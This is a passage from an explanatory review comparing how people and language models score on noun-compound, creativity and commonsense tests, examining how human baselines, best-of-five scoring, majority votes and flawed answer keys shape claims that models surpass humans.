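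GPT-4o graded the answers by rating how strongly the phrase and each of its two parts had the property. For an emergent property, the score was

$$E = \max\{R_{\text{phrase}} - \max(R_{\text{noun}}, R_{\text{modifier}}),\ 0\}$$

where each *R* is a rating. An answer therefore scored well if the property fitted the whole phrase but neither part. For canceled properties, the subtraction ran the other way. The table gives average scores out of 100, with the models answering a plain prompt. The reference answers are the ones in the dataset.

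| Answers | Emergent property | Canceled property | Completed phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, best result | 49.2 | 58.6 | 38.0 |
| o1 (December 2024), average | 43.5 | 68.4 | 32.6 |
| o1, best of five | 60.9 | 78.9 | 49.7 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), average | 40.8 | 55.5 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o, best of five | 57.8 | 72.4 | 38.9 |
| Reference answers | 58.4 | 69.5 | 59.9 |

The students scored higher than o1's average on emergent properties and phrases, and lower on canceled properties. On emergent properties, the students' answers had higher ratings than o1's for fitting the phrase (85.0 against 79.9) and similar ratings for fitting the parts. On phrases, o1's answers had the required property slightly more often than the students' did, but one of the words alone was more likely to suggest it. For example, "burned banknote" is a flawed answer for "useless" because burned things tend to be useless.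 According to the paper's text, no model scored above 27 on this task, but its results table gives o1 a higher score.

The students' lead over GPT-4o doesn't seem to be explained by GPT-4o's role as judge. When two people graded a sample of 30 questions per task, the students still beat GPT-4o with a plain prompt on all three tasks, by 8 to 19 points. The researchers didn't include o1 in that check. o1 trailed the students by only five or six points on each of the two tasks it lost, and the paper gives no margin of error for the students.

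### Why the best of five answers scores higher

The best-of-five rows count only the highest-graded of a model's five answers to each question. If a test-taker has a 40% chance of giving a good answer, the chance that at least one of five independent answers is good is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The score rises because the scorer discards the failures after seeing the grades, not because the test-taker is better at the task. Song and colleagues present these rows as an upper bound and leave them out of their rankings, but someone who compared these rows with the students' row would conclude that both o1 and GPT-4o beat people on every task.

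The scores in the students' row were also selected. One to three students completed each sheet, and the researchers reported "the best result", which could mean the result of the student with the highest average or the best answer to each question. Taking the best student would raise the score modestly, since good and bad luck largely cancel out over 167 or 200 questions. Taking the best of three answers to each question would raise it much more, just as taking the best of five raises the models' scores. Neither method would raise the score on a sheet that only one student completed.

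This difference could determine whether o1 or the students scored higher. If o1's scores on a question roughly follow a bell curve, taking the best of three answers would give about 73% of the gain from taking the best of five. o1 would then score about 56 on emergent properties and 45 on phrases, well above the students. So if the human row shows the best of three students' answers to each question, scoring o1 the same way would put it ahead on all three tasks. If the row shows one student's average, o1's own average is the more comparable figure, and the students keep most of their lead on two tasks. Publishing every student's average would settle which side did better.

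In another test by Song and colleagues, crowdworkers and GPT-4o classified properties as emergent, canceled, inherited from one of the parts or unrelated. The crowdworkers' majority vote was right 81% of the time, against 56% for GPT-4o. The human figure excludes unrelated properties, but GPT-4o would still score only about 57% without them. The comparison favored people, because a majority vote hides individual mistakes and the correct labels came largely from crowdworkers' votes.

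### What people had to do in each study

| Study | Task for people | People and conditions | Models tested | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Explain new compounds | 798 answers from a 2019 experiment | GPT-3 (2022) | Similar types of answer; quality not compared |
| Rambelli and colleagues | None | No people tested | Llama-2, Falcon, Mistral (2023) | No human score |
| *Conceptual Combination in Large Language Models* | Rate paraphrases | Raters supplied the standard | BERT, Llama-2-13b (2018 and 2023) | No human score |
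| Riccardi and Desai | Rate 432 noun pairs each | 150 students, online, for course credit | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bard (April 2023) | People, whose ratings defined the right answer |
| Ichien and colleagues | Interpret metaphors in writing | College students | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4 |
| Song and colleagues | Write properties and phrases | Five paid students, 50–90 seconds a question | Six models up to o1 (December 2024) | Depends on the task and the scoring rule |

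We can't tell from the studies in the table how much of any gap between people and models comes from effort, because none of them varied people's time or pay while keeping everything else the same. Crowdworkers with about half a minute per compound did worse than GPT-3, while students with more time and about four times the pay beat a much stronger model on two tasks. But the students also had different questions, a different grader and a more generous scoring rule. The task matters too. In the CCPT, the same small group of students, at the same rate of pay, trailed o1 by about 10 points on canceled properties and led it by about 6 on emergent ones.

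The model scores are also old. The newest model in the table, o1, dates from December 2024, and current reasoning models may well beat the students' CCPT scores even with a single answer per question. That would show who does better now, but the role of human effort would remain just as uncertain, because the human scores would still come from the same five students.

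## Creativity tests given to people and models

Creativity research has much larger human samples than the studies of compounds and metaphors. It relies heavily on divergent thinking tests, which ask for many or unusual answers instead of one correct one. Researchers have given two of these tests to language models especially often. Models tend to score higher than the average person on both, but that result can change when researchers compare them with the best people or with a group of people.

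### Naming ten unrelated words

The Divergent Association Task (DAT) asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. Names and technical terms don't count. A computer takes the first seven valid words, so a few misspellings do no harm, and represents each word as a vector (a long list of numbers). Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Seven words form 21 pairs, and the score is the average distance within a pair, multiplied by 100:

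$$\text{DAT} = \frac{100}{21}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{v}_j)\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Scores typically fall between 50 and 100. If a list includes both "cat" and "dog", and their distance is 30 instead of the 90 expected for an unrelated pair, the score drops by about three points.

Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared models with 100,000 English-speaking volunteers. The volunteers had heard about the test from news articles, social media or other people, and the paper doesn't mention pay or a time limit. Each model answered 500 times in separate conversations. In the main comparison, GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, Google's Gemini Pro scored about the same, and the other models scored lower. With its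 randomness setting turned up, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores.

The researchers also compared the most creative people with a wider set of models, released up to June 2025. Several models beat the average person, but none beat the average of the top half of people. That average is well above the median, so a model can fall short of it and still outscore more than half of all people. If human scores follow a bell curve, the top half's average is at about the 79th percentile. GPT-4, at the 72nd percentile, would outscore 44% of the people in the top half and still score below their average. Jay Olson, who devised the DAT, describes the result accurately in the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*: "there's a big chunk of people that can outperform them". With GPT-4 at its best setting, 28% of people outscored it.

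The comparison with top scorers also favors people, because the researchers chose the top groups by the same scores they then averaged. Some of those people had probably written a list that was unusually good for them and would do worse on a second try. A model's average includes its bad lists as well as its good ones.

It's also debatable how much creativity the DAT measures. GPT-4 used the word "microscope" in 70% of its lists, and the later GPT-4-turbo used "ocean" in more than 90%, whereas the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4%. The DAT scores each list separately, so repeating words across lists doesn't lower a model's score. GPT-4 also scored higher when the prompt told it to vary the origins of its words, an instruction the volunteers weren't given. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, point out that the test mainly captures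 novelty, while creativity is usually taken to require usefulness or fit as well. When they added a measure of appropriateness, smaller model families often scored as the most creative.

### Results differ between models and between runs

Whether AI beats people on the DAT depends on the model. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, gave the test to 14 models, 100 times each, and compared the scores with those of 8,907 people from an earlier study. The models averaged the 60th percentile of human scores, but seven of them fell below the 50th. Meta's Llama 3.3 averaged the 82nd percentile, GPT-4o the 43rd, and a small DeepSeek model the 23rd.

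Single runs varied even more, from below the 1st percentile to above the 99th. GPT-4.5 averaged the 75th percentile but fell below the human median in six of its 100 runs. A researcher who tested a model only once could therefore have misjudged how it usually compares with people.

The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Haase and colleagues used two versions that differed only in whether they named the Divergent Association Task. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged the 78th percentile when the prompt named the test and the 49th when it didn't. The name may have helped the model draw on what it had learned about the test, although the small DeepSeek model did worse when the prompt included the name.

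This variation helps explain why published results disagree. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 outperformed 96% of people when it always chose the most probable next token. With this setting, a model gives nearly the same list every time, so the result is weak evidence of its usual range. Yet *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* found that models were no more creative on average than diverse samples of people, and that people were ahead among the highest scores.

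### New uses for everyday objects

The Alternate Uses Task (AUT) asks for unusual uses of an everyday object. For a brick, *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* gives building a house as a typical answer and a paperweight as a more creative one. Researchers may score the number of ideas (fluency), the number of categories they fall into (flexibility), their detail (elaboration), and their originality. Human raters judge originality, or a computer measures how far the answer is from the object in meaning.

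In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, Koivisto and Grassini (2023) gave people 30 seconds per object to think of and type uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. They recruited the 256 participants through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and paid them £2 for about 13 minutes, two of which were spent on the four objects. They told participants that quality mattered more than quantity.

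Three chatbots, including ChatGPT running GPT-4, did the same task in 11 sessions each. People typically gave three short ideas, so the researchers asked the chatbots for one to six ideas of no more than three words each. This stopped the chatbots from outscoring people just by giving longer lists or more detail, but it didn't give people more time to think.

Six raters, who didn't know that some answers came from AI, scored originality from 1 to 5. The chatbots' ideas averaged 2.91 and the people's 2.47. Counting only the best idea for each object, the averages were 3.61 and 3.18. In 7% of human trials even the best idea scored below 2, which never happened with a chatbot. The raters were supposed to give a missing answer the lowest score, so someone who thought of a brilliant use just after the 30-second limit could get the same score as someone who wrote nonsense. The chatbots still led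 after the researchers left out the lowest-scoring people, so weak performers don't explain the whole gap.

The claim in the paper's title, that the best humans still outperform AI, is less well supported. A person got the highest score for most of the individual objects, but the study compared 256 people with only 33 chatbot sessions. Even if all the scores came from the same distribution, a person would get the highest score 89% of the time. When the researchers averaged each test-taker's best ideas over all four objects, the top chatbot session was rated higher than the top person, 4.63 against 4.25. The top person was narrowly ahead only on the computed measure of distance in meaning.

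Koivisto and Grassini (2024), in *Author Correction*, fixed a coding error in the analysis of best ideas. The chatbots still led by 0.40 points after adjustment for the number of ideas, and each additional idea was associated with a best score about 0.14 points higher. This suggests that the 30-second limit might hurt people more on their best idea than on their average one, because slow typists get fewer chances at a good idea.

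Haase and colleagues also gave the AUT to their 14 models, and on average every model beat the typical person, with mean scores between the 66th and 78th percentiles. Only 3 of 1,061 responses (0.28%) reached the human top 10%, and they conclude that people are about 36 times as likely to produce such standout ideas. The figures don't quite support that conclusion, because each score may be an average for a whole list of ideas. Each model had to list 100 uses at a time, and the regular number of scores under the creative prompt (exactly 56 for nine models and 112 for the other five) suggests this kind of averaging. An average over dozens of ideas will rarely be exceptional, even if some of the ideas are. The human standard came from 151 people tested by Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, so the top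 10% was about 15 people.

### An admission exam, poems and stories

People had more time and a stronger reason to try in *Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 467 applicants to a master's program in China, who did the tasks at a test center as part of their admission exam. The researchers wrote 13 tasks, such as finding ways to keep warm on a desert island, improving a bicycle, and writing a story based on emojis. Each applicant did about half of them, with 5 to 10 minutes for each idea task or story.

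The best two models, GPT-4 and Claude, averaged the 52nd percentile among the applicants, and all five models averaged the 46th. The five models averaged the 55th percentile in divergent thinking and the 59th in problem solving, but only the 25th in creative writing. The tasks were in Chinese, but language is unlikely to be the main reason for the modest results, since the two Chinese models averaged only the 42nd and 44th percentiles.

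The applicants knew that the exam measured creativity. After first testing GPT-3.5, the researchers realized that some of its prompts hadn't asked for creative answers, so they added this instruction and ran the test again. The change made a significant difference on only one measure. Five psychology students rated the people's answers and GPT-3.5's first answers, and five raters scored the answers from GPT-4 and Claude in a second round. None of the raters knew who had written which answers, but a difference in strictness between the rounds could have raised or lowered the models' scores relative to the people's.

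In the desert island tasks, applicants gave an average of 3.7 valid ideas in five minutes, while GPT-4 gave 12.5 per response. GPT-4's average idea was no more creative than people's, but its best idea was significantly better on both tasks. We would expect this if GPT-4's only advantage were having more tries, so whether it beat the applicants depends on whether we compare average or best ideas.

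Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also found people ahead in writing, but with weaker controls. They asked the three models with the highest DAT scores to invent haikus and film synopses, and took human haikus and synopses from online archives. A computer measured how widely each text ranged in meaning. The people scored higher on both forms, but they had written for their own purposes, with no common time limit, and the researchers think they were probably skilled writers. Many of the human haikus also strayed from the traditional subject of nature, which may have raised their scores. On a measure of how little each text repeats itself, people led on haikus but the models led on synopses. Sun and colleagues provide better evidence that people wrote more creatively, because their participants had the same assignments as the models and human raters judged the results.

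### Ten model answers against ten people

Someone who needs one good idea can ask a model repeatedly or ask several people. Sun and colleagues compared these options by mixing ten answers from one model with answers from randomly chosen applicants and picking the ten best. They looked for the number of applicants at which the people and the model each supplied half of those ten. By this measure, ten answers from GPT-4 or Claude were equivalent to asking about ten people, and ten from GPT-3.5 to asking about eight.

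This result means that one answer from the model was about as good as one person's answer, not that one model was as creative as a team of ten. Two equally good sides would always balance at ten against ten. With 20 answers in the pool, the "top ten" is just the better half, so the result is weak evidence about outstanding ideas.

To compare outstanding ideas, the researchers pooled the human and model answers and took the ten best for each task. People wrote about two-thirds of these. But each task had 200 to 467 human answers and up to 250 from the models, so with all 250 included, people wrote between 44% and 65% of the pool. Their share of the best answers was therefore only somewhat higher than their share of all answers.

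A model's answers can score higher than people's on average, but its best answers can still score lower if its scores vary less. Suppose people's answers average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and a model's average 53 with a standard deviation of 5. If both follow a bell curve, a random answer from the model beats a random person's answer 61% of the time. But nearly 7% of people's answers score above 65, compared with less than 1% of the model's. The best answer from ten people would average about 65, and the best of ten from the model about 61. The model would need around 100 independent answers for its best to match the best from ten people, and someone would have to recognize which one it was.

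Extra answers are less useful when they repeat earlier ones. In the exam study, a model's answers resembled one another more than people's did, and beyond the first ten it took about two more model answers to match one more person. Different models also give similar answers. PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* describes an experiment in which 102 people and 22 models did three verbal creativity tasks, and the models' answers differed less from each other than the people's did. In heise online's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*, the study's leader, Emily Wenger, says that models are less creative than humans "as a group". Each model could still beat the average person, because the group comparison is about how varied the ideas are.

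### Research ideas from experts and a model

Thinking of a new use for a rope takes little specialist knowledge. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) set the much harder task of proposing a research project on prompting language models. They recruited 49 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and gave each ten days to write up one idea. The researchers spent 5.5 hours on average and earned $300 each, with another $1,000 for each of the five best-rated ideas.

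Even so, the experts may not have submitted their best work. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. That is close to their usual standard, which is fairly high because researchers don't usually work on every idea they have.

The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had many more ideas to choose from. For each of seven topics, it received summaries of relevant papers and generated 4,000 short ideas, of which about 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. The model then ranked these by comparing them in pairs. For each topic, the researchers sent reviewers as many of the top-ranked ideas as there were experts who had chosen that topic (between 4 and 11), so the model's entries came from roughly the top 2–6% of its distinct ideas. Unlike in best-of-five scoring, the model made its selection before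 the reviewers graded anything. This is a legitimate way to use a model, but it means the study compares selected ideas from the model with fairly typical human ones.

Another model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, which removed an advantage that fluent prose may have given machine answers in the noun-compound study. Seventy-nine experts then reviewed the ideas without knowing their source, spending about half an hour on each review. On a 10-point scale, they rated the model's ideas at 5.6 for novelty and the experts' at 4.8, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores were almost equal, at 4.9 and 4.7. When a member of the research team hand-picked the best of the model's ideas, the novelty score rose to 5.8 and the overall score to 5.3, but those scores also reflect a human expert's judgment in selecting the ideas.

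Reviewers often disagreed about which ideas were good. When the researchers split the reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed only 56% of the time on whether an idea belonged at the top or the bottom, compared with 50% for guessing. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) therefore had 43 experts each carry out a randomly assigned idea, 19 from people and 24 from the model. The experts spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which a new group of experts reviewed without knowing whose ideas they were.

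The model's ideas lost their lead. Their average effectiveness score fell from 6.0 to 4.1, while that of the human ideas stayed at 4.8. The model's ideas also fell significantly further than the human ideas on novelty, excitement and overall quality. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher on all four measures, but with so few projects, these differences could be due to chance. They are significant only if each review counts as a separate data point, and even then not for novelty. Counting reviews this way overstates the evidence because several reviews concern the same project.

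People working on the model's ideas spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for the human ideas. This difference may have lowered the model's scores, although reviewers rated the code equally good and the projects equally faithful to the original ideas. A more likely explanation is that the first reviewers overestimated the model's proposals. The model had selected its entries by how promising the written proposals looked, and some reviewers had already complained of vague methods and unsuitable datasets.

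### How the conditions compare

| Study | Time for people | Pay or incentive | Attempts | Instructions | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, DAT | No limit mentioned | Volunteers; no pay mentioned | One list per person; 500 per model | Ten nouns, as different as possible | Computer |
| Koivisto and Grassini | 30 seconds per object | £2 for about 13 minutes | One session per person; 11 per chatbot | Quality over quantity; chatbots also had limits on ideas and words | Six blind raters, and a computer |
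| Sun and colleagues | 5–10 minutes per idea task or story | A place on a master's program | One answer per person; usually about 50 rated per model | Be original | Five blind raters in each of two rounds |
| Haase and colleagues | Human scores from earlier studies | Human scores from earlier studies | 100 DAT lists per model and prompt; up to 100 uses per AUT list | Varied for the models | Computer |
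| Si and colleagues, proposals | Ten days; 5.5 hours used | $300, plus $1,000 for the top five | One idea per person; model's top picks from 4,000 per topic | Same topics, template and example | 79 blind experts |
| Si and colleagues, completed projects | Three months; 103 hours used | $20 an hour plus $600 | One project per idea | Keep the core method unchanged | 58 blind experts |

More time didn't consistently improve people's results against the models. People trailed the chatbots with 30 seconds per object, roughly tied with the best models in the exam, and trailed again on novelty after 5.5 hours of work on a proposal. But the tasks, models and judges also changed. Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of time in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*. They repeated the 30-second test alongside a version with two minutes per object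 and new instructions, and concluded that the extra time and new instructions help people to keep up with AI.

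## How human scores on commonsense benchmarks were obtained

Most tests of common sense have an answer key, so they avoid the disputes over judging found in creativity research, although the key can be wrong. The human scores on these tests came under scrutiny after AI systems surpassed several of them and some researchers began calling the systems superhuman.

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced where human benchmark scores came from, concentrating on SuperGLUE and SQuAD. SuperGLUE is a collection of ten English tests, several of which require common sense, such as choosing the likelier cause of an event. SQuAD asks questions about Wikipedia passages. At least one of five leading systems beat people on six of the ten SuperGLUE tests, and the best systems beat them by 8.3 and 4.1 points on the two versions of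 SQuAD.

### The 2023 audit of SuperGLUE and SQuAD

The table shows what the audit found for six of the SuperGLUE tests. The systems answered every question.

| Test | Questions people answered | How answers became a score | Hourly pay | People | Best of five systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 100 of 3,245 | Vote of five | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 100 of 500 | Vote of five | $23.75 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
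| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 500 of 3,000 | Vote of five | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two contexts?) | 300 of 1,400 | Average of four people's scores | Not given | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | All 166 | Vote of four | Not given | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD (reading with common sense) | All 10,000 | Not given | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |

On BoolQ, people answered only 100 questions, 3% of the total. A random sample this small can be fair, but it gives an imprecise score. People got 89 right, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 94%, which includes the scores of all five systems. The systems' lead on BoolQ could therefore be due to chance, even before we consider how hard the workers tried.

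SQuAD's creators advised workers to answer quickly. For the first version, they suggested answering five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each, and paid $9 an hour. For the second, they suggested a minute per question and paid $10.50 an hour.

Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may help to explain the large gap on ReCoRD. That is plausible, but higher pay doesn't consistently go with better human results relative to systems across SuperGLUE. On the six tests where people were paid $23.75 an hour, systems scored higher on three and people on three. Their suggestion that MultiRC's unknown pay rate might explain an 18.2% human error rate is weaker, because the unknown rate could have been high. The 18.2 is also 100 minus people's F1 score, which balances missed answers against false ones, so it isn't the share of questions people got wrong.

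Other conditions raised human scores. In *SuperGLUE* (2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, workers first went through a training phase, and only those who scored at or above the median could continue. Five of them then voted on each question. The resulting score measures the joint answers of five better-than-average workers, which is a higher standard than the answers of one typical person.

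Some conditions raised the human scores and others lowered them, so we can't work out the total effect by counting the problems. An audit can establish that people and systems worked under different conditions, but measuring how many points each difference was worth takes an experiment that changes one condition at a time. Declerck and colleagues accept this limit. They conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, but also that they couldn't claim people were still better.

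### How much a majority vote raises the score

Suppose five people each answer 80% of the questions correctly, and that one person's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$0.8^5 + 5(0.8^4)(0.2) + 10(0.8^3)(0.2^2) = 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205 \approx 0.94$$

The same group of people could get a published score of 80% or 94%, depending on whether researchers average their individual scores or grade the group's majority answer to each question.

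Real people tend to make mistakes on the same questions, which reduces the benefit of voting. Suppose three-quarters of the questions are easy and the rest are hard, and each person has a 95% chance of getting an easy one right and a 35% chance of getting a hard one right. Each person still scores 80% on average. The vote is right on nearly all the easy questions but on only 24% of the hard ones, because most voters usually choose a wrong answer. Overall the vote scores about 81%, a gain of one point instead of 14.

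In *SWAG* (2018), people choose the most likely continuation of a video caption from four options. On 100 questions, a single crowdworker scored 82.8%, a vote of three scored 85%, and a vote of five scored 88%. If their mistakes had been independent, the votes would have scored about 92% and 96%. The vote of five therefore added only about five points to the single worker's score, instead of about 13.

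Whether a system appears to have beaten people can depend on whether the human score comes from one person or a vote. The SWAG paper's first author took the test as an expert and scored 85%, three points below the vote of five people. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, noted that Google's BERT later outperformed individual experts on SWAG, but a system could do that and still score below the vote.

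A vote is a legitimate way to measure what a group can do, and unlike best-of-five scoring, it selects an answer without using the answer key. But comparing a group's vote with a single answer from the model favors people, since a tester could also take a vote across several of the model's answers.

Some rules for combining people's results are more generous than a vote. The human score of 100% listed for *ARC-AGI-2*, an earlier set of puzzles, also comes from ARC Prize's two-person standard. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that nine or ten people typically tried each task, and that solving part of it was enough. If ten people each had a 60% chance of solving each task, 99.8% of the tasks would have at least two solvers. ARC Prize has since changed the baseline for its newer games from the second-best person to more typical play, because the old rule let one unusually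 efficient or lucky run set the standard.

Scoring rules affect models just as strongly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models elementary questions in groups of four close variants. The top five models got 96–98% of single answers right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on repeated runs and on every variant. A person who answers 97% of questions correctly and makes mistakes at random would also lose points under a rule like this, getting all four variants right only about 89% of the time.

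### Wrong and unclear answer keys

Even a careful person loses points when the answer key is wrong. In one BoolQ question, the passage describes shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the keyed answer is that it is bad to wash your hair with it. For a MultiRC question about what affects an object's motion, the key lists "Mass of the object" as correct but "The object's mass" as incorrect. Declerck and colleagues found these examples by reading through datasets, mainly those on which people had scored suspiciously low, so they don't give an overall error rate.

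Some of the alleged errors are debatable. In one item from a test called CommitmentBank, a speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it", and the answer key marks "they should abolish it" as false. The auditors object that not believing something is different from believing it false. They are right about the literal meaning, but in everyday English the sentence usually means that the speaker opposes abolition.

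A trained system can gain from errors in an answer key if the errors follow a pattern. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong. A person who answers every question correctly scores 95%, while a system that has learned to reproduce half of the errors and answers everything else correctly scores 97.5%. The leading SuperGLUE systems could have gained in this way because their developers trained them on thousands of examples labeled in the same way as the test. Random errors don't help, because a system couldn't learn from the training examples to prefer "Mass of the object" to "The object's mass".

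When Nangia and Bowman measured human performance on GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, they found that the official answers to one test followed patterns that were hard to capture in short instructions. The test asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Crowdworkers who saw 20 examples scored 80.4%, while BERT, which had trained on 364,000, scored 89.3%. When the researchers trained BERT on only 1,000 examples, its score fell to 77.8%, below the human score. BERT's lead clearly came from the large training set, but that set may have taught it more than the patterns in the official answers, since BERT also got worse on most of the other tests when it had less data.

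The researchers also compared scores on only the questions on which all five workers agreed, to remove those with unclear instructions. On the Quora test, BERT's lead shrank from 8.9 points to 3.1. Across GLUE, people's lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Declerck and colleagues take the wider gap to confirm that unclear guidelines had often penalized people. But selecting questions by human agreement would raise the human score even if every instruction were clear and every key correct. In the earlier example of five independent people who are each right 80% of the time, a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. BERT gets no such boost, because nobody selected the questions by whether BERT was likely to be right.

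Declerck and colleagues tested WiC's answer key by putting six of the benchmark's questions to 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen. Most people disagreed with the key on three of them. According to the key, for example, "fall" has the same meaning in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but 17 of the 24 people who answered said it didn't. Individual answers matched the key 52% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. All three disputed questions were also on the auditors' list of doubtful ones, so this result doesn't mean that half of WiC is faulty.

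General-purpose models have less opportunity to learn the quirks of a benchmark's answer key, because they are usually tested without first being trained on its examples. An early version of ChatGPT tested this way scored 64.6% on WiC, compared with 77.7% for the best specialized system. It also scored below people on all five SuperGLUE tests for which the audit reports ChatGPT's scores. Current models are much stronger, but a high score on an old test is hard to interpret because the questions and answers may have been in their training text.

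### People disagree about what is common sense

Anyone scoring answers against a corrected key would still be assuming that sensible people agree on one answer to each question. Storks, Gao and Chai (2019) state this assumption in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, a survey of earlier benchmarks, where they expect commonsense knowledge to be "roughly typical to all humans".

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, used a survey instead of an answer key. They used ratings of 4,407 statements by 2,046 Mechanical Turk workers in the US. The statements included plain facts, lines from political emails and sayings such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Each worker rated 50 statements chosen at random, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people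 would. On average, 23 people rated each statement.

The researchers then calculated how often each person agreed with the majority (consensus) and how often they correctly predicted the majority's view (awareness). They combined the two into a score for common sense:

$$\text{commonsensicality} = \sqrt{\text{consensus} \times \text{awareness}}$$

Someone who shares the majority view on 70% of statements and predicts it on 90% would score about 79%. The researchers scored 35 language models the same way and compared each model with each person on the 50 statements that person had rated.

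Twenty-five of the 35 models fell below the human median. The best, Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x22B, outscored 64.5% of people. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus outscored only about a third, although it had surely been trained on far more text than any of the workers had read. Most of the models had to give a yes-or-no answer immediately, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do with time to reason.

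The percentages are also imprecise, because 50 statements are too few to rank individuals reliably. Suppose every person would agree with the majority on 80% of all possible statements and a model on 84%. The model would be better than everyone, but if its errors were unrelated to theirs, it would outscore only about 70% of them on a set of 50 statements. Mixtral's 64.5% could therefore reflect a small advantage over nearly everyone or a large advantage over some people.

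A high score also doesn't mean that someone is right, because the score measures how typical a person's views are. Twelve of the 21 people who rated the saying about success agreed with it, so the other nine lost credit for doubting a made-up statistic. An ordinary benchmark can have the same problem, but readers can't tell from its answer key how evenly people would have split.

The researchers also calculated how widely people shared and recognized the majority view of each statement. When they split the workers at random into two halves, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60. They see this as evidence that people really do hold different beliefs about what is obvious. But some of the disagreement must be noise, because each half had only 11 or 12 ratings per statement and some workers probably clicked carelessly. Asking the same people again a week later would help separate lasting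 differences of opinion from carelessness.

Nguyen and colleagues also cite audits of commonsense benchmarks in which new raters disagreed with up to a quarter of the official answers. If a quarter of a test's answers are open to dispute, people who reason perfectly well could score 75% because they see some things differently from the test's designers.

### Two tests with 2026 model scores

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations, with many trick questions. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives a human score of 83.7%, based on nine people. Earlier versions of SimpleBench listed OpenAI's o1-preview at 41.7% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. By September 8, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5% (Tabbit's *SimpleBench*, 2026), both above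 the human score.

Tabbit, which makes an AI web browser, reports that the nine human participants were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and that each answered 25 random questions. Even if we treat the 225 answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 89%. Claude Fable 5.1's 2.9-point lead over the human average is well within that margin. People and models were scored similarly, since the human figure is an average and each model's score is an average over five runs of 213 questions, as Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes. If five independent people with the same average had voted on each question, they would have scored about 97% and beaten the model. That estimate assumes people make errors independently, but they are especially likely to make the same mistake on trick questions.

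The standard prompt tells models that they "always pick the most realistic answer" and instructs them to think step by step. This advice helps on a test full of trick questions, so a fair comparison would require giving people the same hint.

People score much higher than models on a newer test that uses images and videos. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes questions such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. Twenty people scored 93.1%, answering in their own words under the same conditions as the models. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% at its highest reasoning setting. The published breakdown by confidence fits one human answer to each of the 522 questions, so the human figure doesn't come from a vote.

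The researchers selected questions on which people agree. From an initial 3,466, they kept only those that three reviewers in a row had approved, and rejected any with a disputed answer. This probably raised the human score by removing the kind of disagreement that Nguyen and colleagues measured. It doesn't explain why GPT-6 Astra failed nearly half of the remaining questions, since clear questions should be easier for models too.

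Haste and limited knowledge can't explain this gap either, because both would have lowered the human score. But the gap partly reflects perception rather than common sense. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed answers from the 25 models by cause and attributed 53% to perceptual errors, such as misjudging an object's size or the direction it was facing. On SimpleBench, which is all text, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.6%, almost exactly the human score.

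## Experiments that change people's time, pay and instructions

Coil and Shwartz thought haste was one likely reason GPT-3 beat their crowdworkers at interpreting noun compounds. Few experiments that vary people's time, pay or instructions use noun compounds, so most of the evidence on the effect of haste comes from reasoning problems and creativity tests.

### Judging a new compound and explaining it

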